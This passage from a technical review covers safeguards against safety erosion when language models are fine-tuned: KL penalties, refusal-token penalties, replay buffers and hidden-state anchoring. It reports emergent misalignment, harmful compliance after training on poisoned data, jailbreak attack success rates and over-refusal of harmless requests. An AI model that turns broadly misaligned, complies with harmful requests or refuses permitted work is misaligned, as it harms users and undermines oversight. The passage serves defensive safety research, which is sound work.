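| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
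| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

No setting eliminated general misalignment without also weakening what the model learned in-domain. The code dataset was easier, with general misalignment already down to 0.5% at λ = 0.03 and the in-domain rate still at 50.2%. Some of the benefit may reflect slower learning, with general misalignment appearing late in training. A run without the penalty, stopped at the same in-domain rate, would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

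Interleaving did better on this trade-off, probably because its examples come from outside the narrow domain. It hardly affected in-domain learning on the 7B model, and results on that model improved further when the examples were chosen by how differently aligned and misaligned models score them. But interleaving left many more incoherent answers. After training on the security data, 26% of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent with interleaving, compared with 19% with no safeguard and 2% with KL. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned under the scoring rule, which may make interleaving, but not KL, look somewhat safer than it is.

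LDIFS had almost no effect at any weight from 0.01 to 1.0, though a much larger weight might behave differently. It used the same prompts as KL, so coverage can't explain the difference between the two.

Every misalignment figure here comes from a single training run. The paper reports both 2.2% and 3.0% for the 7B model with λ = 0.1 on the legal data, so small differences between methods mean little. Re-scoring a subset of the answers with GPT-4o changed the rates but not the ranking of the methods. Domingues and colleagues warn that rates from this kind of test depend on its few questions, its judge and its thresholds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to surface features of the training data. In its experiments, differences in response length explained much of the apparent, almost immediate recovery from emergent misalignment that a few aligned examples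 produced. These limitations are unlikely to reverse the wide gap between KL and no safeguard.

### What the penalty costs on harmless tasks

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers needs to know whether the penalty blocks legitimate learning. Kaczér and colleagues built a test in which arithmetic symbols change meaning. In the first altered tier, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10.

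| Training method | Normal arithmetic | Altered, tier 1 | Altered, tier 2 | Altered, tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.7% |
| Interleaving | 35.9% | 28.5% | 35.1% | 38.2% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the altered symbols. The result is more extreme than the weight λ = 0.1 would suggest. If the starting model comes first in the divergence and the software averages both loss terms over tokens, the distribution that minimizes the loss at each position is a blend:

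$$q = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,P_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,P_0$$

P_task puts all its probability on the token in the training answer, and P₀ is the starting model's distribution. At λ = 0.1, the new answer should get about 91% of the probability. If the divergence takes the models in the opposite order, the new answer should still get a little over two-thirds when the starting model gave its token a one-in-a-million chance. Both versions of the penalty should therefore allow at least some correct answers. The penalty may have been stronger than its nominal weight, for example because the software summed the divergence over tokens but averaged the task loss, or training may have ended too soon. Either way, a λ that works in one codebase may be far too strong or too weak in another.

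A more realistic task gave the opposite result. The Faroese dataset FoQA asks a model to answer questions by extracting text from a passage in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Copying from a passage may be so close to what the starting model already does that the penalty barely interferes with learning the task. These are also single runs. Five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning varied by only about 0.7 points (one standard deviation), so the three-point gain looks real, but the KL run was not repeated.

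In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, scores averaged over three runs fell more gradually as the penalty grew. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left it below its starting score.

### Narrow solutions that last only as long as the penalty

In the medical experiment above, the penalty suppressed the bad medical advice along with the general misalignment. A penalty on prompts from other domains can separate the two. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studies why models trained on narrow harmful data become broadly misaligned rather than learning only the narrow task. Their research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes using KL regularization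 to preserve behaviour outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not answer general questions in a misaligned way. The method worked for full LoRA adapters of rank 32 and for very small interventions, including a single vector added to the model's hidden states.

A model can therefore learn a narrow solution, but ordinary training tends not to find it because the general solution is better by the measures that training responds to. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment achieves a lower loss on the task data and is more robust to perturbations of the learned change. Kaczér and colleagues add, in their account of this work, that it requires a smaller change in the weights. A reader's comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offers a conjecture about the lower loss that fits the reported results. A narrowly misaligned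 model must first recognise that a question is medical, and when it fails to, it gives the harmful training answer a very low probability and incurs a large loss. A model that is always misaligned avoids this loss because it doesn't need to recognise the topic.

The narrow solution is also fragile. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team found that misalignment spreads beyond medicine again after a little more training without the penalty. The task data had still been pushing the model away from the narrow solution, and the penalty had kept it there.

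This matters for any model that goes through several rounds of fine-tuning. A developer might use a well-chosen reference set, confirm that the model behaves well on and off it, and hand the model to a customer who continues training on similar data without the set. The developer's tests would have been accurate, but they could not show how little further training would undo the result. Soligo's experiments used intentionally harmful data, so it is unclear whether protection against the milder erosion caused by harmless data is equally short-lived.

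### Training with a safety prompt and testing without it

A penalty computed on reinforcement-learning prompts can miss the conditions in which people use the model. Latif and colleagues added a safety prompt in training and removed it for testing. They were trying to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning, which already gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of the harmful requests in their test.

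During training, the safety prompt instructed the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses, and the grades became the reward. One version used GRPO with a KL penalty weighted at 0.04, sampling eight responses to each prompt and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. Two versions used evolution strategies, trying 30 random changes to the weights at each step. One of these also anchored the weights by moving them 0.5% of the way back to their starting values at every step. The test used 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

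| Model | Training prompts | Unsafe responses in plain chat | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B before training | – | 15.4% | – |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 1,000 | 15.3% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Evolution strategies | 30 | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) |
| Evolution strategies, anchored weights | 30 | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) |

The GRPO run's metrics looked good during training but did not predict how the model would perform in plain chat. The run had the highest average reward of the three, and its score on 40 validation prompts, with the safety prompt present, rose from 0.845 to 0.906 between steps 50 and 150. Its logged KL stayed below about 0.002 nats per token.

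The logged KL has several weaknesses as a safety measure. GRPO software usually estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone. If δ is the log-probability of that token under the starting model minus its log-probability under the current one, the estimate is

$$\kappa = e^{\delta} - \delta - 1$$

For a token whose probability has gone from 0.2 to 0.4, δ is −0.69 and κ is 0.19. Averaged over tokens drawn from the current model's own distribution, κ equals the KL divergence with the current model first. But Latif and colleagues, like many developers, sampled in a way that favours likely tokens and never picks the least likely ones, so their average is not an accurate estimate. Even if it were accurate, 0.0019 nats per token would add up to 1.4 nats per response, since responses averaged around 750 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, that would allow the unsafe rate to change by up to 84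 percentage points even with the safety prompt in place, and the logged figure gives no limit for plain chat.

Even without a guarantee, the plain-chat unsafe rate did not get worse in this run. The mathematics results suggest that GRPO still changed the model more than the low KL and unchanged unsafe rate could imply. Accuracy on 200 competition problems outside the training data fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, and the number of problems left without a final answer roughly doubled to 49. The drop in accuracy just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). If the drop is real, it is an off-coverage regression that did not show up in the logged KL.

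Earlier exploratory GRPO runs are more worrying. Those that used 30, 50 and 100 training prompts ended with unsafe rates of 21.3%, 23.7% and 19.5%, all above the untrained model's 15.4%. The paper does not document whether their settings matched the main run's, so these figures are only a reason to look further.

The best-controlled comparison is between the two evolution-strategies versions, which differ only in the anchor. Anchoring lowered the unsafe rate by a further 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). Unlike the KL penalty, the anchor does not depend on any prompt, so removing the safety prompt does not change what it constrains. The anchor may have helped by damping random movement caused by noisy rewards. The comparison with GRPO is much less controlled, because that run used different prompts and a different amount of sampling. Each method had only one training seed, the same Claude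 model graded both training and testing, and the researchers had already used the test prompts to evaluate earlier runs. They also did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from refusing harmless requests.

### Penalties on a short list of tokens

A full KL penalty restricts the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are unrelated to refusing. Two recent methods restrict only a few, aiming to preserve refusals while leaving the model free to learn.

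Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a method called PACT in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. To build its token list, they gave harmful questions to the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had it write safe responses. At each position in those responses, they compared the probabilities that this model and its pretrained version, which has had no safety training, assigned to every token. The list contains the 50 tokens whose probability increased most, on average, from the pretrained model to the safety-trained one. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", as well as "or", "but" and the comma.

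Adding a fixed bonus to the scores of these 50 tokens reduced the pretrained model's attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. The same interventions on random tokens had almost no effect. Boosting words such as "I cannot" is evidently enough to make the model refuse, but the small effect of blocking them suggests that the model can often avoid harmful answers without them.

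PACT computes its penalty on the task data, at every position in the training answers. It compares how the starting and current models divide probability among the listed tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose probability safety training raised most. If the task data contains harmful examples, the starting model may itself no longer favour refusal when given a harmful prompt and the beginning of a harmful answer. PACT therefore blends in a second reference, for which the starting model is given only the answer so far, without the prompt.

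In the main tests, 10% of the task data were harmful examples. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on a news-classification task, HarmBench attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time without a safeguard and 13.5% of the time with PACT. The rate for the starting model was 7.0%.

| Penalty | Attack success on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| KL over the 50 listed tokens | 69.0% |
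| With greater weight on the most important tokens | 51.5% |
| With the no-prompt reference | 10.5% |
| With that reference fading later in the answer | 13.5% |

The list alone contributed only four points, and the largest drop came from the reference without the prompt. Nobody has combined that reference with a penalty over the whole vocabulary, so it is unclear how much the list matters. When the task data contained no harmful examples, attack success was 8.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% with PACT. The evidence for PACT therefore comes mostly from poisoned data, which contain harmful requests that the penalty can act on.

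*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) uses a simpler penalty called safety token regularization. It penalizes squared changes in the logits, or raw scores, of hand-picked common refusal words ("I", "cannot" and "can't"). This penalty also uses the task data. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA at rank 32 raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.0% to 31.7%. Constraining just the word "I" brought it back to 0.0%. After training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the rate was 62.3% without the penalty and 0.0% with it. Bach and Tran used larger penalty weights for riskier datasets, which assumes the developer knows in advance which data are risky.

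Both methods have a coverage problem in the vocabulary as well as in the prompts. The probability of "I" depends on every token's logit, so it can change even if the logit of "I" stays constant. Suppose a response can begin with only "I" or "Sure", and their logits are 10 and 5. The model begins with "I" 99.3% of the time. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 15, that falls to 0.7%, but a penalty on the logit of "I" alone is still zero. PACT may have a similar gap. If it rescales the current model's probabilities to add up to 1 within the list, all 50 tokens could become ten times less likely without increasing the penalty.

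The list also rests on the assumption that safe behaviour is a refusal beginning with certain English tokens. A refusal in Hindi uses other tokens, and an agent may refuse by not issuing a command. In English, "I" can begin "I'd be happy to help" as well as "I can't help with that". The misaligned answers in Kaczér's experiments were replies to ordinary questions, which a safe model would not have refused.

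Safety on Llama-2 still improved when Bach and Tran constrained randomly chosen tokens instead of refusal words, which suggests that the choice of words may matter less than it seems. The penalty may work partly by limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model in general. If so, it could also give some protection to refusals that use none of the listed words. Neither paper tested this in another language or with an agent.

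## Replay buffers: mixing stored safety examples into training

Replay, or experience replay, comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Researchers in that field call the stored examples a buffer or memory. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding just 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, made models like LLaMA substantially safer, but that adding too many made the models refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. Later work has repeatedly found the same trade-off.

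### The loss, term by term

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado write the loss so that two kinds of replay can be switched on separately:

$$L = \text{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta\,\text{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

X and Y are the prompts and answers in the task data, and X_r and Y_r are the prompts and responses in the buffer. CE is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. The β term therefore trains the model to write the stored responses the same way it learns the task answers. MSE is the mean squared error between the current logits and Z_r, the logits the model produced for the same stored responses before fine-tuning. It averages over every position in a response and every token in the vocabulary.

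Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives supervised replay. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives logit distillation, also called dark experience replay. Combined replay sets both to 1.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) proposed dark experience replay for image classifiers. The method saves the network's logits during training and later trains the network to match them. Logits hold information that labels lack, such as that a particular 2 looks rather like a 3. The method matches logits instead of probabilities because converting logits to probabilities loses some of that information. Since the logits are saved at random moments during training, when the network may be wrong, the paper also proposed a version that trains on the true labels as well, which can correct bad logits.

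In safety training too, supervised replay teaches the supplied answer, while distillation preserves whatever the starting model did, including its faults. Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful prompt with either a refusing token or a complying one, and the two have equal logits, so it refuses half the time. Cross-entropy on a stored refusal is 0.69 at that point and falls as the refusal becomes more likely. Squared error against the starting model's logits is already zero, and any change in the logits increases it, including a change that makes the model safer.

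Combining the two terms gives a compromise that depends on how the software averages the squared error. If the vocabulary had only these two tokens, the combined loss would be lowest at a refusal probability of 66%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changes to two logits hardly affect the average, and the loss is lowest at 99.97%. The two terms can therefore have equal weights but unequal influence, although distillation restrains a real model more than this example suggests because each update changes many logits at once.

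### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (October 2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code generation, German-language summarization and science questions, one after another, with 5,000 examples of each. The buffer held 500 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. They added all 500 to the task data at every stage.

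Without replay, safety eroded in all six possible task orders. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order mattered a great deal. On Llama, attack success was only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences that finished with them. Three rounds of code training alone added 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so the damage did not require a variety of tasks.

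The researchers compared all the replay methods on three of the six orders. The table gives averages over those three, so its figures without replay differ slightly from those above. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
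| | No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Logit distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Combined | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | Starting model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Logit distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Combined | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. Mistral still carried out nearly half of the harmful requests. Llama remained safe but refused about three-quarters of the hard harmless requests, a rate that ordinary fine-tuning had cut to 11.1%. Distillation therefore prevented a useful change as well as a dangerous one.

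The researchers kept a harmful prompt in the buffer only if the starting model already refused it, and a harmless one only if the starting model already answered it. The buffer therefore contained no faults for distillation to preserve. Mistral's faults on HarmBench survived distillation because no part of the loss pushed the model to correct them. Supervised replay nearly eliminated those faults, even though it trained on refusals of other requests that Mistral would have refused anyway. Its effect spread to requests outside the buffer, including harmless ones, as the rise in over-refusal shows.

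None of this was visible in the task scores. Mistral's average score for code, for instance, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Internal measurements were also a poor guide. Distillation preserved the model's original refusal direction better than supervised replay did, but attacks succeeded far more often with distillation.

The main contrast is fairly well supported. A control run that used the replay software with both replay losses set to zero changed average attack success by at most 3.3 points. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a single order on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, supervised replay ended at 1.2% attack success and 91.6% over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard, compared with 2.1% and 82.4% for distillation and 2.1% and 79.0% for the starting model. Automated judges scored all the responses, and no human checked the judges for errors.

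The researchers also tested the models on three other sets of harmful requests. Mistral trained with combined replay scored far below the starting model on all three. Llama's results were less consistent.

| Attack success on Llama | Starting model | No replay | Supervised | Distillation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.8% | 33.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | 1.2% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
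| JailbreakBench | 3.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| OR-Bench-toxic | 4.1% | 28.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

On OR-Bench-toxic, combined replay ended 0.6 points above the starting model. This is weak evidence of a regression, because the difference is smaller than the variation between task orders. But a developer who tested only on HarmBench would have concluded that combined replay made Llama about five times safer than it was originally, even though it made no improvement on OR-Bench-toxic's English requests. Comparisons with the two separate methods are less certain, because their figures average three task orders, while the combined and no-replay figures average six.

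All four sets contain fixed requests in English. The models had just learned to summarize in German, and the study did not test whether they would refuse harmful requests in German.

### Over-refusal on the harmless side of the boundary

The rise in Mistral's over-refusal is a case of overreach. It is also a regression outside the buffer's coverage, because the buffer poorly covered harmless prompts that are hard to tell apart from harmful ones.

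The buffer's harmless prompts may have been the wrong kind. Its harmful prompts were plain requests, while its harmless ones came from a part of WildJailbreak that imitates the elaborate framing of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. A model could fit both groups by refusing plain requests that sound dangerous and answering elaborate ones. It could then wrongly refuse harmless requests in XSTest and OR-Bench-hard, which are mostly plain. If this explanation is right, the model might also have become more willing to follow harmful requests in a jailbreak framing, but the study did not test adaptive or multi-turn attacks.

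Raising the share of harmless examples in the buffer helped somewhat. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this using combined replay on Mistral in two task orders. They kept the buffer at 500 examples and changed the mix from 70% harmful and 30% harmless to half of each.

| Order and buffer mix | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, German, code; 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
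| Science, German, code; 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| German, code, science; 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| German, code, science; 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points but was still almost four times the starting rate. Attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

Matching the harmless examples more closely to the harmful ones seems to work better. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one jailbreak-style harmless prompt for each harmful training prompt reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, and of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose by 3 to 5 points. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless features of the harmful training prompts, which the model learns to treat as reasons to refuse.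 In that paper, 248 harmless examples built around those features gave a better balance than about 22,000 general-purpose ones from Alpaca.

The wording of the stored answers also has a large effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a refusal into its statement ("I can't help with that") and its rationale, which explains why the request is a problem. With 1,024 safety examples, a Llama-3.1-8B model complied with 24% of the safe prompts in XSTest when trained on statements alone and 71% when trained on rationales alone. It complied with 1% and 3% of harmful AdvBench requests, respectively. When the number of statement-only examples increased from 256 to 2,048, compliance with the safe prompts fell from 48% to 16%, so a larger buffer of bare refusals may simply teach the model to refuse more.

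Developers sometimes combine both kinds of error in one number. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) uses a balanced safety score:

$$S = \text{refusal accuracy on harmful prompts} - \gamma \times \text{over-refusal rate}$$

The weight γ sets how heavily the score penalizes an unnecessary refusal relative to a harmful answer. With γ = 1 and one minus attack success as the refusal accuracy, Mistral's scores depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. With OR-Bench-hard, the starting model scores 34.9, supervised replay 32.6, distillation 35.2 and combined replay 32.4, so replay appears to have achieved almost nothing. With XSTest, the same four models score 43.1, 71.0, 45.4 and 75.6, and combined replay looks like a large improvement. A developer should report the two rates separately, as *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* also recommends, and choose harmless test prompts that resemble what users will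 ask.

### Replay from the original safety data

Alssum and colleagues (December 2025) tested replay under favourable conditions: they trained the starting model themselves, so they knew exactly which safety examples it had learned from. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or Python code. The buffer held a sample of the harmful prompts, equal in number to 5% of the task data, which they replayed using logit distillation. In some runs, harmful prompts with harmful answers made up 10% of the task data.

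| Task | Attack success, clean data: no replay / distillation | Task score, clean data: no replay / distillation | Attack success, 10% harmful data: no replay / distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% / 0.5% | 24.8 / 22.0 | 76.7% / 2.3% |
| Sentiment | 6.2% / 0.7% | 95.4 / 94.4 | 78.3% / 5.9% |
| Code | 46.4% / 0.5% | 20.7 / 18.9 | 86.9% / 1.7% |

Distillation kept attack success below 6% in every case but lowered task performance by one to three points. Attack success reached only 4.8% even when 30% of the mathematics data were harmful. With 10% harmful data, reducing the buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised attack success from 2.3% to 3.5%.

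Two alternatives were more fragile. A-GEM uses the same buffer but only to check each update. If the task gradient conflicts with the gradient on the stored examples, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{task}} \leftarrow g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

This prevents an update from raising the loss on the buffer, at least for small steps, but does not repair damage that has already accumulated. Attack success stayed below 2% with clean data but reached 6.8% to 16.6% with 10% harmful data. Another method, which penalized changes to hidden states on the task data and used no stored safety examples, held attack success on mathematics to 2.7% with 10% harmful data. With 20% harmful data, attack success rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation from the buffer. A penalty computed on partly harmful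 task data is evidently much less dependable than stored safety examples.

The over-refusal results are harder to interpret because Alssum and colleagues do not give the refusal rate before fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, the distilled models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts, while the models without replay refused about 1%. Distillation may have added refusals or only preserved those the starting model already made. The results from Mistral and Llama make preservation more likely, but the buffer here contained no harmless prompts that would have kept the models from refusing more of them.

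The main limitation for other developers is that these stored examples came from the same data that had made the model safe. For harmful prompts, the mismatch between the stored examples and the original safety data, a term in Chen and colleagues' bound on the safety gap, was therefore close to zero. Companies rarely publish their safety data, even when they release a model's weights.

### When the original safety data are unavailable

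A developer without the original data can use a public safety dataset, but the answers in it may be worse than the model's own. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, with and without one safety example for every hundred task examples. Attack success averaged 20.24% without safety examples, 7.50% with random examples from the Aegis dataset and 59.23% with random examples from BeaverTails. The researchers attribute the increase to noisy samples in BeaverTails. The safety examples themselves apparently trained the model to behave less safely, which is a different problem from displacement.

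In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) instead generate the replay data from the starting model. They tell the model that it has refused a specific request about a topic and ask it to repeat that request. They also write the opening words of its reply, so that the model continues by inventing a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, ranging from animal abuse to copyright. They remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests and unusually predictable or unpredictable text, then have the model answer the rest. When a separate classifier flags an answer as unsafe, they tell the model that the request is harmful and have it write a refusal to replace the answer.

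The resulting examples made up 10% of the training data. The table shows the share of unsafe responses on four sets of test prompts, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | Starting model | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
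| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

BeaverTails seriously harmed three of the four models, even though Fang and colleagues had first removed every response it labelled unsafe. The self-generated data left all four models safer than they had started. OLMo2 is the only one whose original safety data are public, and replaying them gave 0.60%, about the same as the self-generated data.

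Most of the benefit on Llama3 came from the rewritten refusals. Replaying the model's unedited answers reduced the unsafe share only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Dropping the unsafe answers brought it to 4.99%, and replacing them with refusals brought it to 0.58%. The small effect of unedited answers makes sense, because cross-entropy on a model's own samples is a form of distillation. If P₀ is the starting model's distribution over responses and P_θ is the current one, then on average

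$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0}\big[-\ln P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(P_0) + \text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

where H(P₀), the entropy of the starting distribution, does not depend on the new weights. Training on unedited samples therefore pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, and only the rewritten answers tell it to do better.

The rewriting step can also introduce mistakes. One request that Llama3 generated asked for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and the model agreed to help. Fang and colleagues present this as a failure that rewriting should fix, though many novelists would call the request reasonable. They did not measure over-refusal. Rewritten refusals make up half of the replay examples whenever enough are available, so some of the improvement may come from the kind of blanket caution that supervised replay produced in Mistral.

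Self-generated safety data also depend on which requests the model generates. Fang and colleagues argue that their data are a reliable proxy for the original safety data and that the difference between the two sets of requests is minimal. Their evidence is a similarity score between 0 and 1, measured on OLMo2. The self-generated requests score 0.455 and the answers 0.646, while three public datasets average 0.293 and 0.244. The self-generated data are clearly closer to the original than the public datasets are, but a score of 0.455 for requests hardly establishes a minimal difference. Their theorem measures the difference in requests by KL divergence, which is infinite if the original data contain any kind of request that the model never generates.

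A model can probably reproduce much of what its safety training covered, at least on topics the developer names, but it is less likely to produce examples of what that training missed, because the template prompts it for requests it would refuse. The 38 topics are categories of harm, and the template is an English sentence that elicits a single request, so nothing in the procedure prompts the model for Hindi, a long conversation or an agent with access to email. A developer could write templates for these too, but would first have to know they were missing. Even then, a model with weak safety training in Hindi would probably give poor Hindi answers to replay.

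### Overfitting the buffer

A model that sees the same few hundred examples repeatedly may memorize them. *Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) studied this in image classifiers that learned up to five tasks in sequence. Replay raised average accuracy over all tasks by 7 to 60 points, depending on the dataset. But on the hardest dataset, the loss on the stored images fell to zero while the loss on other images from the same task rose.

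One proposed explanation is that training on the new task moves the weights away from the old solution until the loss on the stored examples starts to rise steeply, then settles near that point. A small buffer gives an inaccurate estimate of where the loss on the full old task starts to rise, so weights with low loss on the stored images can already have a much higher loss on the old task as a whole.

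Larger buffers reduced the problem. Accuracy on a sequence of tasks from the CIFAR-10 dataset rose from 46.7% with 100 stored images to 65.1% with 500 and 70.7% with 1,000. Finishing each task with a few updates on the stored images alone also helped, because it moved the weights back from the slope. With 100 stored images, this raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 72.9% to 82.3%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 points.

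The test images belonged to the same classes as the stored ones, so this failure occurs even within a buffer's coverage. Safety replay often has the opposite problem, where the model generalizes too broadly from the stored examples. An image classifier must learn many distinctions from its buffer, but a language model can fit a buffer of refusals by learning one simple response, and Mistral gave that response to far more requests than it should have.

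Adding more safety data does not always make a model safer. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the proportion of Aegis examples sometimes raised attack success again, and suggest that the model had overfitted to the limited range of risks in the selected examples. Fang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with self-generated data. When replay grew from 10% to 30% of the training data, Llama3's unsafe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on GSM8K. They attribute this to noise in the additional data, but there may also have been too few rewritten refusals. At 30%, the buffer would need about 1,075 of them to fill half of it. Fewer than a tenth of the generated answers are typically unsafe, so at most about 1,900 would be available to rewrite before filtering, and probably far fewer for a model as safe as Llama3. Once these ran out, a larger buffer would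 contain a growing share of unedited answers, which had done little for this model.

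## Anchoring internal representations and weights

KL penalties and replay mostly act on a model's outputs. A developer can instead anchor the model's hidden states, hoping that many differently worded harmful requests produce similar hidden states. If they do, a few examples might protect against many requests. Some methods anchor the weights and use no examples.

### Hidden states and the refusal direction

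A language model passes text through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds an update to that vector before passing it on. The first token of a response depends on the last layer's vector for the final token of the prompt.

To find a model's refusal direction, researchers run it on harmful and harmless prompts, record the hidden states at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

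$$r = \text{mean state on harmful prompts} - \text{mean state on harmless prompts}$$

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 112 prompts of each kind. They build on a study of 13 open models by Arditi and colleagues. In that study, removing this single direction from the hidden states almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals.

The projection of a hidden state onto the refusal direction measures only how far the state points that way. If the direction is (1, 0, 0), the states (3, 1, 0) and (3, −8, 5) both have a projection of 3. To check whether fine-tuning has moved the direction itself, researchers recompute it afterwards and take the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. A cosine of 1 means the direction is unchanged, and 0 means it has turned by 90 degrees.

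### Anchoring the last hidden state

The penalty on final hidden states that Lu and colleagues use is called Safety Bottleneck Regularization, and they presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. For K harmful prompts, called anchors, whose original final hidden states are h₀, it is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x_i) - h_0(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state by a fixed vector for that token, so if the state stays the same, the probabilities do too. Anchoring an earlier layer is much less effective because later layers can undo the constraint. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned, 76.8% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% with it at layer 30, and 5.8% with it at layer 32, the last layer.

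In the main experiments, one in ten training examples paired a harmful request with a harmful answer. The table gives averages over four tasks for Llama-3.1-8B with eight anchors.

| Method | What it constrains | Harmful responses | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
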